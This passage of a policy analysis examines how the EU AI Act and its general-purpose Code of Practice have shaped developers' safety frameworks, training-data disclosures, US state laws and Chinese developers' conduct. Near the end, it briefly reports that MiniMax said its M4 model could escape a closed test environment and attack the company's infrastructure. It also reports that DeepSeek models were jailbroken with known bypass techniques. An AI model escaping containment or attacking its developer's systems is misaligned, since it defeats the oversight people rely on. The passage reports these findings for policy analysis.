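The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta refused and kept selling in Europe. But refusing meant extra scrutiny, so the choice was not entirely free, and the Code imposed requirements that developers had not set themselves. Before the Code, a developer could publish a safety policy and quietly change it. A signatory has to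 send the AI Office each new version and explain what it changed and why. It also has to report incidents that it might prefer to keep private.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting on safety. In March 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety document for it. A signatory to the Code must, without delay, give the AI Office at least its reasons for releasing a model, but the full report could still arrive three weeks after the release.

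But much of the safety chapter describes what the leading developers already did or had promised to do. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks with levels of dangerous capability in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Meta had a framework before it rejected the Code. OpenAI's framework also predated the Code, and in July 2026 the company explained how its safety work matched the Code, as Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*.

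The signatures suggest that the safety chapter required relatively little that was new. xAI accepted only this chapter, although it is the longest and most technical, and Google's stated concerns were mostly about other things. Developers would probably have resisted more if the chapter had required much more testing than they already did, or set a limit on risk that they had not chosen. Still, a company can easily drop a promise it has made only to itself when a competitor is about to release a better model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the chapter as a minimum standard that may shape what people expect of frontier developers worldwide. Those expectations could make it harder for developers to abandon the safety practices they already had.

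Meta's later conduct suggests that it objected more to oversight by a regulator than to the commitments themselves. In September 2026, Meta and xAI joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI in signing a White House pledge on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The pledge left American developers to regulate themselves, whereas signing the Code would have given the AI Office a detailed standard for judging Meta.

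## August 2025 to July 2026: what companies and other lawmakers changed

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaking them until 2 August 2026. Developers therefore risked little by neglecting them during that year. If foreign companies changed their practices in that period, the threat of an EU fine was probably not the only reason.

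Researchers have looked for the Act's influence in company disclosures, developers' safety documents, products and American state laws. A company's mention of the Act is weak evidence because it takes almost no effort. A document that only EU law requires is stronger evidence, and a product that changed for American customers would be stronger still.

### Companies that cite the Act

In July 2026, the Thomson Reuters Foundation published an analysis of 2,973 companies worldwide. Of those that cited the AI Act in their governance disclosures, 47 per cent were headquartered outside the EU. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo* that the foundation called this evidence of a Brussels effect, but one that was "not yet broad-based".

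The 47 per cent is a share of a small group. Only 13 per cent of the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53 per cent of those, or about 205 companies, cited the Act. About 96 of the 205 were outside the EU, which is 3 per cent of the whole sample. About 34 of those 96 (35 per cent) were American.

Hajdari writes that these foreign companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but a company that sells AI in Europe isn't exempt just because its head office is in Seattle. Many of the 96 may simply have acknowledged a law that binds them. Nearly 40 per cent were information technology firms, which are especially likely to have European customers for AI products.

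The foundation also worked from public information, so it would count a company that mentioned the Act in its annual report but tested nothing, and miss one that changed its practices without publishing anything about it. According to Thomson Reuters, 72 per cent of companies in the same dataset conducted no AI impact assessments. Only 12.4 per cent required a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do so.

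Foreign companies that cited the Act did better than EU companies on basics such as having an AI plan and board oversight. This may be due more to the kind of company that cites the Act than to the Act's effects. A company in Tokyo that cites a European regulation, for example, probably already has a large legal department and careful governance.

Citations are much rarer among people who share models online. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for distributing AI models and datasets. Of more than 4.2 million description pages, 1,394 (0.033 per cent) mentioned the Act. About four in five of those contained short statements about compliance or responsibility, some of which passed responsibility to whoever used the model. The statements rarely explained how anyone had complied. One developer claimed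 an exemption because its model had used fewer than 10^23 operations, mistaking the Commission's rough guideline for a rule in the Act.

The low figure is unsurprising, since many of these pages belong to hobbyists or describe small variants of other people's models. But Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that statements about GDPR compliance are more common.

### Safety frameworks

Much of what the Code's signatories do cannot count as an effect of the Code, because developers were already doing it beforehand. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared public documents from more than a dozen companies with the safety measures in the Code's third draft. It found a great deal of alignment, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

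Developers kept publishing frameworks after that. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The timing is consistent with the Code's influence, but also with that of a promise companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added sections to their frameworks during 2025 on harmful manipulation, misalignment and models that copy themselves. The Code requires signatories to assess manipulation, which American state laws on frontier models do not cover. But not every developer revised its framework when the duties began. In November 2025, Anthropic's current version dated from May and OpenAI's from April, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator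 Risk Governance* (2025). Google DeepMind's dated from September.

The frameworks still committed companies to rather little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear justification. Many frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for important decisions, such as whether to pause development.

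These scores measure written promises against a demanding standard, not compliance with EU law, and a company may do more or less than it promises. But they suggest that the duties had not produced detailed public commitments in their first months. The full frameworks that signatories send to the AI Office may be more precise.

Two later documents show more clearly what developers wrote because of regulation. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's new law, SB 53, and "other regulatory requirements". It covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI models and loss of control. Anthropic said much of it evolved from practices it had followed for years under its voluntary 2023 policy. It also argued that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning such practices under competitive pressure.

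OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It counts a harm as severe if more than 50 people die or the damage exceeds $1 billion, thresholds that come from American state law. It also includes harmful manipulation, a category that comes from the EU. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The EU category is now in OpenAI's worldwide document, but without the risk tiers that OpenAI has set out for the other three risks.

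Anyone in the world can read this framework, but not all of its promises apply everywhere. OpenAI promises to update its report on a model if the case for the model's safety has materially weakened, but only for models subject to the AI Act. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is the provider in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, while an American company in the group is accountable to California. This mix of one global standard and separate regional ones resembles how developers handle privacy. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe. It found that developers changed such policies mainly because of product launches and regulatory action, and that they often responded to regulators late.

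### Training-data summaries

The summary of training content is a better test of the AI Act's influence than a safety framework. Leading developers did not usually publish such summaries before the Act, and the AI Office requires its own template, so a developer that fills it in is clearly responding to EU law.

At first the leading developers did not publish the training-data summaries that the EU AI Act requires. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty took effect, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. Both gave only very brief descriptions of their training data, much as they had for earlier models, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. Mistral's disclosure was little better.

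In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz had still not found a proper training data summary from a leading developer (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, 2026). They assessed five summaries, mostly from small open-source projects, and passed all but the one for Microsoft's Phi model. The Swiss project behind the Apertus model got top marks. Small teams could evidently do the work, so cost is a poor excuse for the large developers. Blankvoort and colleagues presumed that the large developers were taking advantage of the year without enforcement.

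The number of summaries then rose quickly. By mid-2026, Maynard, a blogger who collects them, had found summaries for eleven models from seven providers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, but none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. On 7 August, five days after the Commission gained its power to fine, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries, including some from those three companies.

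The duty was the same in August 2026 as in August 2025, but the Commission could now enforce it. That is fairly strong evidence that the prospect of fines, perhaps helped by bad publicity, changed what developers published. It also counts against the idea that large companies comply with EU rules as soon as the rules apply.

Most of the summaries reveal little. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, mostly gave them a C for transparency and a C or D for usefulness. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template calls for them. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. The lab also thought 20 models lacked a summary, but that figure depends on when a new version counts as a separate model. For example, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The omission could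 be lawful if Sol is only a modest modification of Luna.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how general the answers can be. OpenAI dated the summary 2 September 2026, the day before it placed the model on the EU market. The summary gives the amount of training text as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the template's highest band. It names one public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl. In the template's entry for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists types of site, such as academic repositories and government resources.

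There is only one version of GPT-6 Astra, so Americans learn as much from the summary as Europeans do. But this kind of disclosure doesn't change the model. OpenAI says in the summary that its crawler is designed to respect websites' instructions not to use their content for training, and it makes no exception for sites outside Europe. OpenAI had already said this about its crawler in 2023, before the EU finished writing the Act.

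### Signatories and the rest

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Companies that signed the Code scored slightly higher than those that did not, as would be expected if the Code made companies more open. The difference arose mostly because signatories disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues had changed the indicators and added companies, so part of the fall may come from the new method. But several companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. Mistral, which signed the Code, lost 37 points, more than Meta, which refused to sign. Mistral also didn't send the researchers its own report in 2025, and companies that did scored considerably higher.

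*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of 39 language models for the German public sector, gave a similar result. Models from signatories averaged 27.6 for transparency, against 26.3 for the rest. Signatories disclosed more about use and deployment but less about training data and computing power. One plausible reason is that more of the other companies' models were open-weight, and a developer that publishes a model's parameters also has to describe its structure.

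Neither comparison can show what signing caused, because the companies chose whether to sign. But a large effect on public disclosure would probably have been visible, and none was.

### Other reasons to publish

American state law is the main alternative explanation for developers' new documents. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, seven months before EU fines became possible, and Anthropic named it as the reason for its new framework. A second Californian law, which covers training data, took effect at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic responded with broad descriptions that left out specific datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Californian law could therefore explain a developer's general openness about training data, but not its use of the AI Office's template.

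Customers may influence developers more than either government does. The three companies with the highest scores in the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. They averaged 78, against 36 for a middle group that included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A bank, for example, wants to know what model it is buying and can ask before it signs a contract. European law may still prompt such questions, through the kind of contract clauses that Okoro and Radeljić describe.

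There is little sign that insurers demanded safety documents before covering developers. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several American insurers had instead asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from some policies.

### Products that Europe got late or not at all

Companies have often delayed AI products in Europe, but mostly because of laws other than the AI Act.

Apple announced in June 2024 that it would not release Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, to EU users that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to open some functions to rivals. The features reached iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, several months after British users got them. In September 2025, Apple gave the same reason for excluding EU users from the launch of live translation through its earphones. They got that feature in December.

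Meta's delays were about personal data. In June 2024 it postponed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, after the Irish regulator asked it to stop its plan to train on Europeans' public posts. It launched the assistant in the EU in March 2025. In July 2024 Meta also said it would withhold its next Llama models that could process images, citing an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Axios reported that the problem was the GDPR, not the AI Act. Mark Zuckerberg and 48 others later complained in an open letter about "inconsistent regulatory decision making". Pinsent Masons' *Let data be used to train AI, EU urged* links that complaint to the use of European data for training.

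Some delays have no clear legal cause. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but did not offer it in the EU or the UK until the end of February 2025. It did not publicly blame a particular law. Companies have an interest in blaming regulation for delays that have several causes, such as translation or a shortage of computing power. In June 2026, EU and British customers lost access to Anthropic's strongest models because of an American order unrelated to European rules.

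One withdrawal does have a stated link to the AI Act. Stability AI retired versions 2.0 and 2.1 of its image generator Stable Diffusion, partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements for the EU AI Act", according to a Hugging Face discussion found by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues. It also wanted to tidy up its range of models. The withdrawal was worldwide, but Stability AI lost little by it, because the models dated from 2022 and newer ones had replaced them.

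The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* observes that some American companies have responded to EU technology laws by redesigning only their European services. There is no well-documented case from the first year of the duties in which a developer changed a leading frontier model worldwide because of the AI Act. Developers could have made such changes without announcing them, and the AI Office is better placed than the public to know because it receives the full safety reports.

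### California, New York and Illinois

American states passed frontier-model laws that resemble the EU Code. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's signed the RAISE Act in December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. CSIS compared these laws with the Code and several other texts.

| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required | Required | Required | Required |
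| Outside evaluation or audit | Required, with exceptions | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, mostly through a separate EU law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Large-scale manipulation | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

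CSIS thinks the states probably did not copy the EU, despite the similarities. The most influential early document was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations that most of the state bills later used. California's legislature then passed SB 1047, which went further than the AI Act by providing for the full shutdown of dangerous models. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, before the EU had published the first draft of the Code.

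CSIS prefers the term "coevolution" for this process. The same few companies lobbied in each jurisdiction, and some of the same experts advised more than one government. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the writing of the Code's safety chapter. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair for the Code's transparency chapter and co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. The states also copied one another. After California settled on disclosure without heavier duties, New York cut its bill back to match.

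This account is mostly convincing, though some European influence is possible. An expert who had spent a year negotiating the Code is unlikely to have forgotten it when advising California. But the states left out the distinctively European parts, which are the best test of that influence. None of the three laws covers manipulation or fundamental rights, and none lets an official designate a smaller model as dangerous.

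OpenAI tried to give the Code a more direct role in August 2025, when it wrote to Newsom asking California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI wanted to avoid a second set of rules for itself, whereas Siegmann and Anderljung had foreseen companies lobbying to burden their rivals. California did not accept the Code as a substitute. By June 2026 OpenAI was instead proposing a federal law that would build on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

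### Ten times the compute

The laws cover different models, so they are less alike than they look. The AI Act's safety duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26, and their main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's estimates in May 2026 showed three models above the higher threshold and about fifteen between the two. By those estimates, the EU threshold covered about six times as many models.

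The gap became more important on 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The threshold that American lawmakers chose to identify the most powerful models therefore misses some of them. Outsiders' estimates of the number of operations had typically been too high.

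Anthropic treats itself as covered by SB 53 and publishes a framework for its models, so the gap may make little practical difference to Claude, but a less willing developer could use it to avoid publishing one. Larkmoor's model took 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than a fifth of California's threshold. If Larkmoor has trained nothing larger, SB 53 does not require it to publish a safety framework, however capable the model is. But the AI Act's safety duties apply as soon as Larkmoor sells the model in Paris.

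Kaplan did not say how many of the models were also below 10^25. The EU's lower threshold will stay effective for longer, but better training methods will make it less effective too. If Larkmoor learned to build an equally capable model with a third of the compute, it would need only 6 × 10^24 operations, and the model would also fall outside the EU's safety duties unless the Commission designated it.

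## 2025 and 2026: Chinese developers under European rules

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within days its free chatbot overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store. The company was less than two years old, reportedly had fewer than 200 employees, and had no office in Europe. It had done little to prepare for European law. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) points out that its privacy policy did not mention the GDPR, although Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023 had shown developers what European regulators would ask for.

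### Acting against a company with no European office

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante found that the app was no longer in the stores but the website still worked for people who had already registered. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy (*Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025).

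DeepSeek could not use the GDPR's one-stop shop, because only a company with an EU establishment has a lead authority. Regulators in 13 European jurisdictions opened investigations, according to Christakis's *DeepSeek and the China data question*. But DeepSeek also had no office, staff or obvious assets in Europe. The Italian order threatened two companies at an address in Beijing with fines and criminal penalties. A year later, the order was still in force and DeepSeek was still operating worldwide.

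Greece's regulator got a quicker result by asking for less. On 21 May 2025, it ordered DeepSeek to appoint a representative in the EU, as the GDPR requires. A week later DeepSeek named Prighter, a firm in Vienna, and the regulator closed its case the next day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hellenic Data Protection Authority closed investigation into DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence application*. Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators may do better to enforce specific duties that a company has either met or not. This duty was also easy to meet, since DeepSeek could hire a representative without changing its chatbot.

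On 6 May 2025, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection told DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German app stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did not comply, so in June the Commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). Both companies have European subsidiaries, which made them easier to reach than DeepSeek, but the report did not bind them and they kept the app in their stores.

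Apple and Google may have had good legal reasons to refuse. Christakis argues that the GDPR's rules on transfers, which Berlin relied on, do not apply when a foreign company collects data directly from users, although the regulation's other duties still do. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that Berlin's method would leave app stores to judge complicated privacy disputes, and that an app could be illegal in one member state and acceptable in another.

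European governments also took measures that did not require DeepSeek's cooperation. Regulators in Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Lithuania warned the public about the chatbot. Belgium and the Czech Republic banned it from government work, and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions barred its staff from using it. The British government otherwise treated using DeepSeek as a personal choice, but warned that users' data would go to China.

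### What DeepSeek changed

In February 2025, DeepSeek added a European section to its privacy policy that set out users' rights and the company's legal grounds for processing data, and disclosed that its servers were in China. Christakis and Raj reported in January 2026 that Europeans still could not stop DeepSeek from training on their conversations, but Christakis later quoted an opt-out in the company's policy. Regulators would find it hard to check whether the opt-out works. DeepSeek continued to store Europeans' data in China, which was Berlin's main complaint.

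Italy's competition authority, which also protects consumers, had more success than the Garante. It began investigating in June 2025 whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that its chatbot could invent information, and closed the case in return for binding commitments, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments* (2026). DeepSeek promised to display a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window and to invest in reducing such errors, according to the Italian Competition Authority (2026). The French developer Mistral agreed to similar warnings.

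DeepSeek also promised to translate its terms and conditions into Italian, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. The company had told the Garante that it had no plans to enter the Italian market, and the Garante's ban was still in force.

DeepSeek cooperated much more fully in South Korea. It admitted that it had overlooked Korean privacy law, suspended new downloads for ten weeks from February 2025, and stopped sending users' prompts to another Chinese company, Beijing Volcano Engine. Christakis and Raj think DeepSeek took the Korean regulator more seriously because the regulator had previously ordered a company to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. They also suggest that Korea may have mattered more to DeepSeek than any single European country.

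DeepSeek, a small company, may have struggled to answer a dozen European authorities with different demands, while in South Korea it could regain access to the whole market by satisfying one regulator. Market size alone cannot explain the difference between the two cases, since the EU has more than eight times as many people as South Korea.

### Why open weights weaken the threat

DeepSeek also published R1's trained parameters under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the model. A company in Milan can run R1 on its own servers without sending any data to China. The Italian order applies to DeepSeek's chatbot service, so it does not prevent this use.

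This weakens market pressure on the developer. If the EU shut DeepSeek out, European companies could keep using the copies they had, and DeepSeek would lose no revenue from those copies because it earns nothing from them. In the earlier formula for whether a developer stays in the EU, its European earnings E are then close to zero, so any cost of compliance is too high.

Moving the model to a European server does not make it safer in other ways. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models and tried 17 known ways to bypass their safeguards. Christakis reports that the models complied with 94 to 100 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 5 to 12 per cent for American models. CAISI is not a neutral judge of a Chinese competitor, but other researchers can download the same models and repeat the tests.

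### A Chinese model on a Dutch server

Qinghe and Waalhost are invented companies. Qinghe, in Hangzhou, trains a model on 40 trillion tokens, using 100 billion parameters for each token. The training takes about 2.4 × 10^25 operations by the rule of thumb given earlier. Qinghe publishes the parameters for anyone to download.

The download makes Qinghe a provider in the EU. Because training the model took more than 10^25 operations, Qinghe does not qualify for the open-source exemption and must meet the full safety duties.

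Waalhost, a Dutch cloud company, downloads the model and sells an insurer in Rotterdam access to it. Like the software company in Marseille, Waalhost would be the provider of any chatbot it built on the model, but not normally of the model itself.

Waalhost then trains the model further on a billion tokens of Dutch insurance documents, which takes about 6 × 10^20 operations. Under the Commission's guideline, Waalhost would become a provider of the modified model if this training used a third of the original compute, or 8 × 10^24 operations, which is more than 13,000 times as much.

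Suppose Qinghe ignores the AI Act. The AI Office can demand that Qinghe withdraw the model, but Waalhost would still have its copy. The Office's powers over general-purpose models apply mainly to their providers, so it is unclear what the Office could order Waalhost to do about the model. The insurer may have more influence, because it can switch to another cloud company or model if Waalhost cannot supply the safety tests it asks for.

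The position changes if Qinghe's licence clearly excludes the EU. Tencent's licences for several Hunyuan models excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea. If Waalhost ignored the exclusion and built the model into a product for European customers, the Commission would treat Waalhost as the model's provider. Because Waalhost has the parameters, it could at least test the model for dangerous capabilities.

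### Which Chinese models the safety duties cover

Some well-known Chinese models may fall below the threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek says it trained V3, the model it built R1 on, on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each one. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. R1 would reach the threshold only if its extra training used about twice as much compute as V3. The Commission could still designate either model as posing systemic risk, and the size of the training data is among the factors it can consider, according to Pinsent Masons.

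Chinese developers may also get wrong advice about which models the full safety duties cover. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, says the duties apply to frontier models with at least 70 billion parameters. The AI Act has no such rule. A large model can need less compute than its size suggests, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token.

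### Who has signed, and who has a representative

No well-known Chinese developer was on the European Commission's list of signatories to the Code of Practice for general-purpose models in September 2026. Chinese developers had also not signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Huxiu. About 190 organisations had signed the labelling code by August, including Meta, which had refused to sign the Code of Practice. Lenovo was the only Chinese company that Huxiu named among the signatories.

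DeepSeek appointed Prighter under the GDPR. The AI Act requires a separate appointment, though the same firm can do both jobs. Prighter's *EU AI Act Authorised Representative Services for Global Innovators* displays the logos of two Chinese customers, the developer MiniMax and the video generator Kling AI, but does not specify which service they bought. Prighter's founder, Mätzler, confirms in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the firm represents providers of general-purpose models under the Act.

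A Chinese developer can lack a representative under the AI Act without breaking it. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk do not need one, and providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as R1, have until August 2027 to comply. Newer models such as DeepSeek-V4 do not get this extra time.

It is uncertain how many Chinese developers have published training-data summaries. The duty to publish them covers open models too, so a summary on the AI Office's template would be good evidence that a developer accepts that the Act applies to it. It is also unclear which Chinese developers the AI Office has contacted. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia in August 2026. Henna Virkkunen,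 the commissioner responsible, did not name them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### Rules at home

China has regulated public chatbots since August 2023, two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect. Its Interim Measures for generative AI require content to follow "Core Socialist Values" and avoid disrupting the economic or social order. Providers must monitor what their systems generate, and the government often requires them to register and undergo algorithm audits, according to *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025). The AI Act doesn't require chatbots to support a political ideology, but it requires more of developers than the Interim Measures do on dangers such as weapons and loss of control.

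The Chinese rules cover services for the public in mainland China, but they may also affect the models Europeans use. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did, even when CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers. Some of this could come from Chinese training data, but the rules give developers a strong reason to train models this way. A developer that builds censorship into a model's parameters would have to train a second version to remove it for Europe, so Chinese rules may reach users abroad much as EU rules do through the de facto Brussels effect.

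Chinese developers' safety commitments on more severe risks are mostly voluntary. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu were among the first to sign the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, which include research on frontier risks. DeepSeek apparently signed too, though its name appears as "DeepQuest" in the English translation. Fewer Chinese companies joined the international commitments made in Seoul in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted only Zhipu, and MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

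Chinese industry bodies organised two more agreements in 2026, both about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Baidu and other companies backed a July pact on personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). In November, a research institute under China's industry ministry led a broader agreement with Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and others. It covers security and user protection, but the participants also promise to speed up the use of agents in industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

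Around the start of December, DeepSeek published a policy on managing "systemic risk", with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. The AI Act uses the same phrase, and the policy came about three months after the Commission's requests for information. The shared phrase and the timing are weak evidence of European influence. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says developers were responding to wider use of AI and more capable models.

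MiniMax's release of M4, its latest model, looks even less like a response to EU rules. The company said the model could escape from a closed test environment and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. It restricted some capabilities in the public version and planned to give them only to selected research institutions in China. A developer worried mainly about the AI Act would have little reason to limit those capabilities to Chinese institutions.

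Chinese rules therefore explain Chinese developers' practices better than EU rules do, most clearly on political content. European regulators have mainly changed what DeepSeek tells its users and whom they can contact.

### Will they comply?

The case that Chinese developers will comply rests on European demand. In June 2026, an American order cut European customers off from Anthropic's strongest models, and companies became more interested in models they could run themselves. Chinese models are also cheap. Huxiu reports that Lindy, which makes AI assistants, cut its model costs by about 95 per cent by moving from Claude to DeepSeek-V4, and that the Estonian company Floxy saved about 92 per cent with an earlier DeepSeek model. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software, and a customer that large can insist on documents that individual chatbot users wouldn't request.

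But heavy European use may bring in little money. A company that cut a €1 million annual Claude bill by 95 per cent by switching to DeepSeek would spend €50,000, and might pay all of it to a European cloud company. According to Christakis and Raj, Microsoft researchers found that use of DeepSeek's own chatbot remained low in Europe and North America, though they put its market share at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus and 43 per cent in Russia. Low use does not prove that regulation worked, since Europeans also had plenty of American chatbots to choose from.

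The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with turnover below €500 million therefore faces a maximum of €15 million, which the Commission might never collect if the developer has no European assets. Alibaba, which has European business to protect, had turnover of about $137 billion in the year to March 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $4 billion if the Commission counted the whole group.

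Alibaba is therefore much more likely to comply than a company that only publishes free models. DeepSeek will probably keep meeting specific demands that are easy to meet, as it did in Greece, while resisting changes to where it stores data or how it trains. That could change if it started selling directly to large European companies.

Huxiu warns that China could restrict exports of its most advanced models' parameters if Chinese developers sign EU codes to expand in Europe. European companies could then keep the models they had already downloaded but would lose access to new ones, even if the developers were willing to comply with EU law. Developers that don't sign, however, would face higher compliance costs and have less say in how the EU develops its rules.

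## February 2025 to July 2026: the US government pushes back

Some Chinese developers can ignore European rules because they earn little in Europe. American developers earn much more there, but their government has opposed the EU's digital rules. At an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He complained about the costs of the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, and said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing declaration, which China signed.

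In the same week, the Commission announced it would drop a draft directive on compensation for harm caused by AI. It had proposed the directive in 2022 and negotiators had made little progress since, so the timing is only weak evidence that Vance influenced the decision.

### Tariffs and visa bans

| Date | What the American government did | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | President Trump threatened tariffs over digital taxes, fines and rules that burden American companies | Platforms |
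| April 2025 | The US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several governments to oppose the draft Code of Practice | AI |
| 21 August 2025 | In a joint trade statement, the United States and the EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" | Digital rules in general |
| 25 August 2025 | Trump threatened new tariffs, and limits on chip exports, against countries with digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory | Platforms |
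| 24 November 2025 | Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in EU digital rules | Platforms |
| 16 December 2025 | The US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, naming SAP, Spotify and Mistral among others | Platforms |
| 23 December 2025 | The State Department barred five Europeans from the United States | Platforms |

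The visa bans followed the Commission's €120 million fine on X under the Digital Services Act. One of the five people banned was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner. He had also been responsible for the AI Act, but the State Department's complaint was about online speech. The bans also covered Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later estimated how many sexual images Grok had made.

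The United States put similar pressure on Britain. In December 2025 it suspended a technology agreement with the UK that covered AI, reportedly because of British food standards and the UK's tax on digital services.

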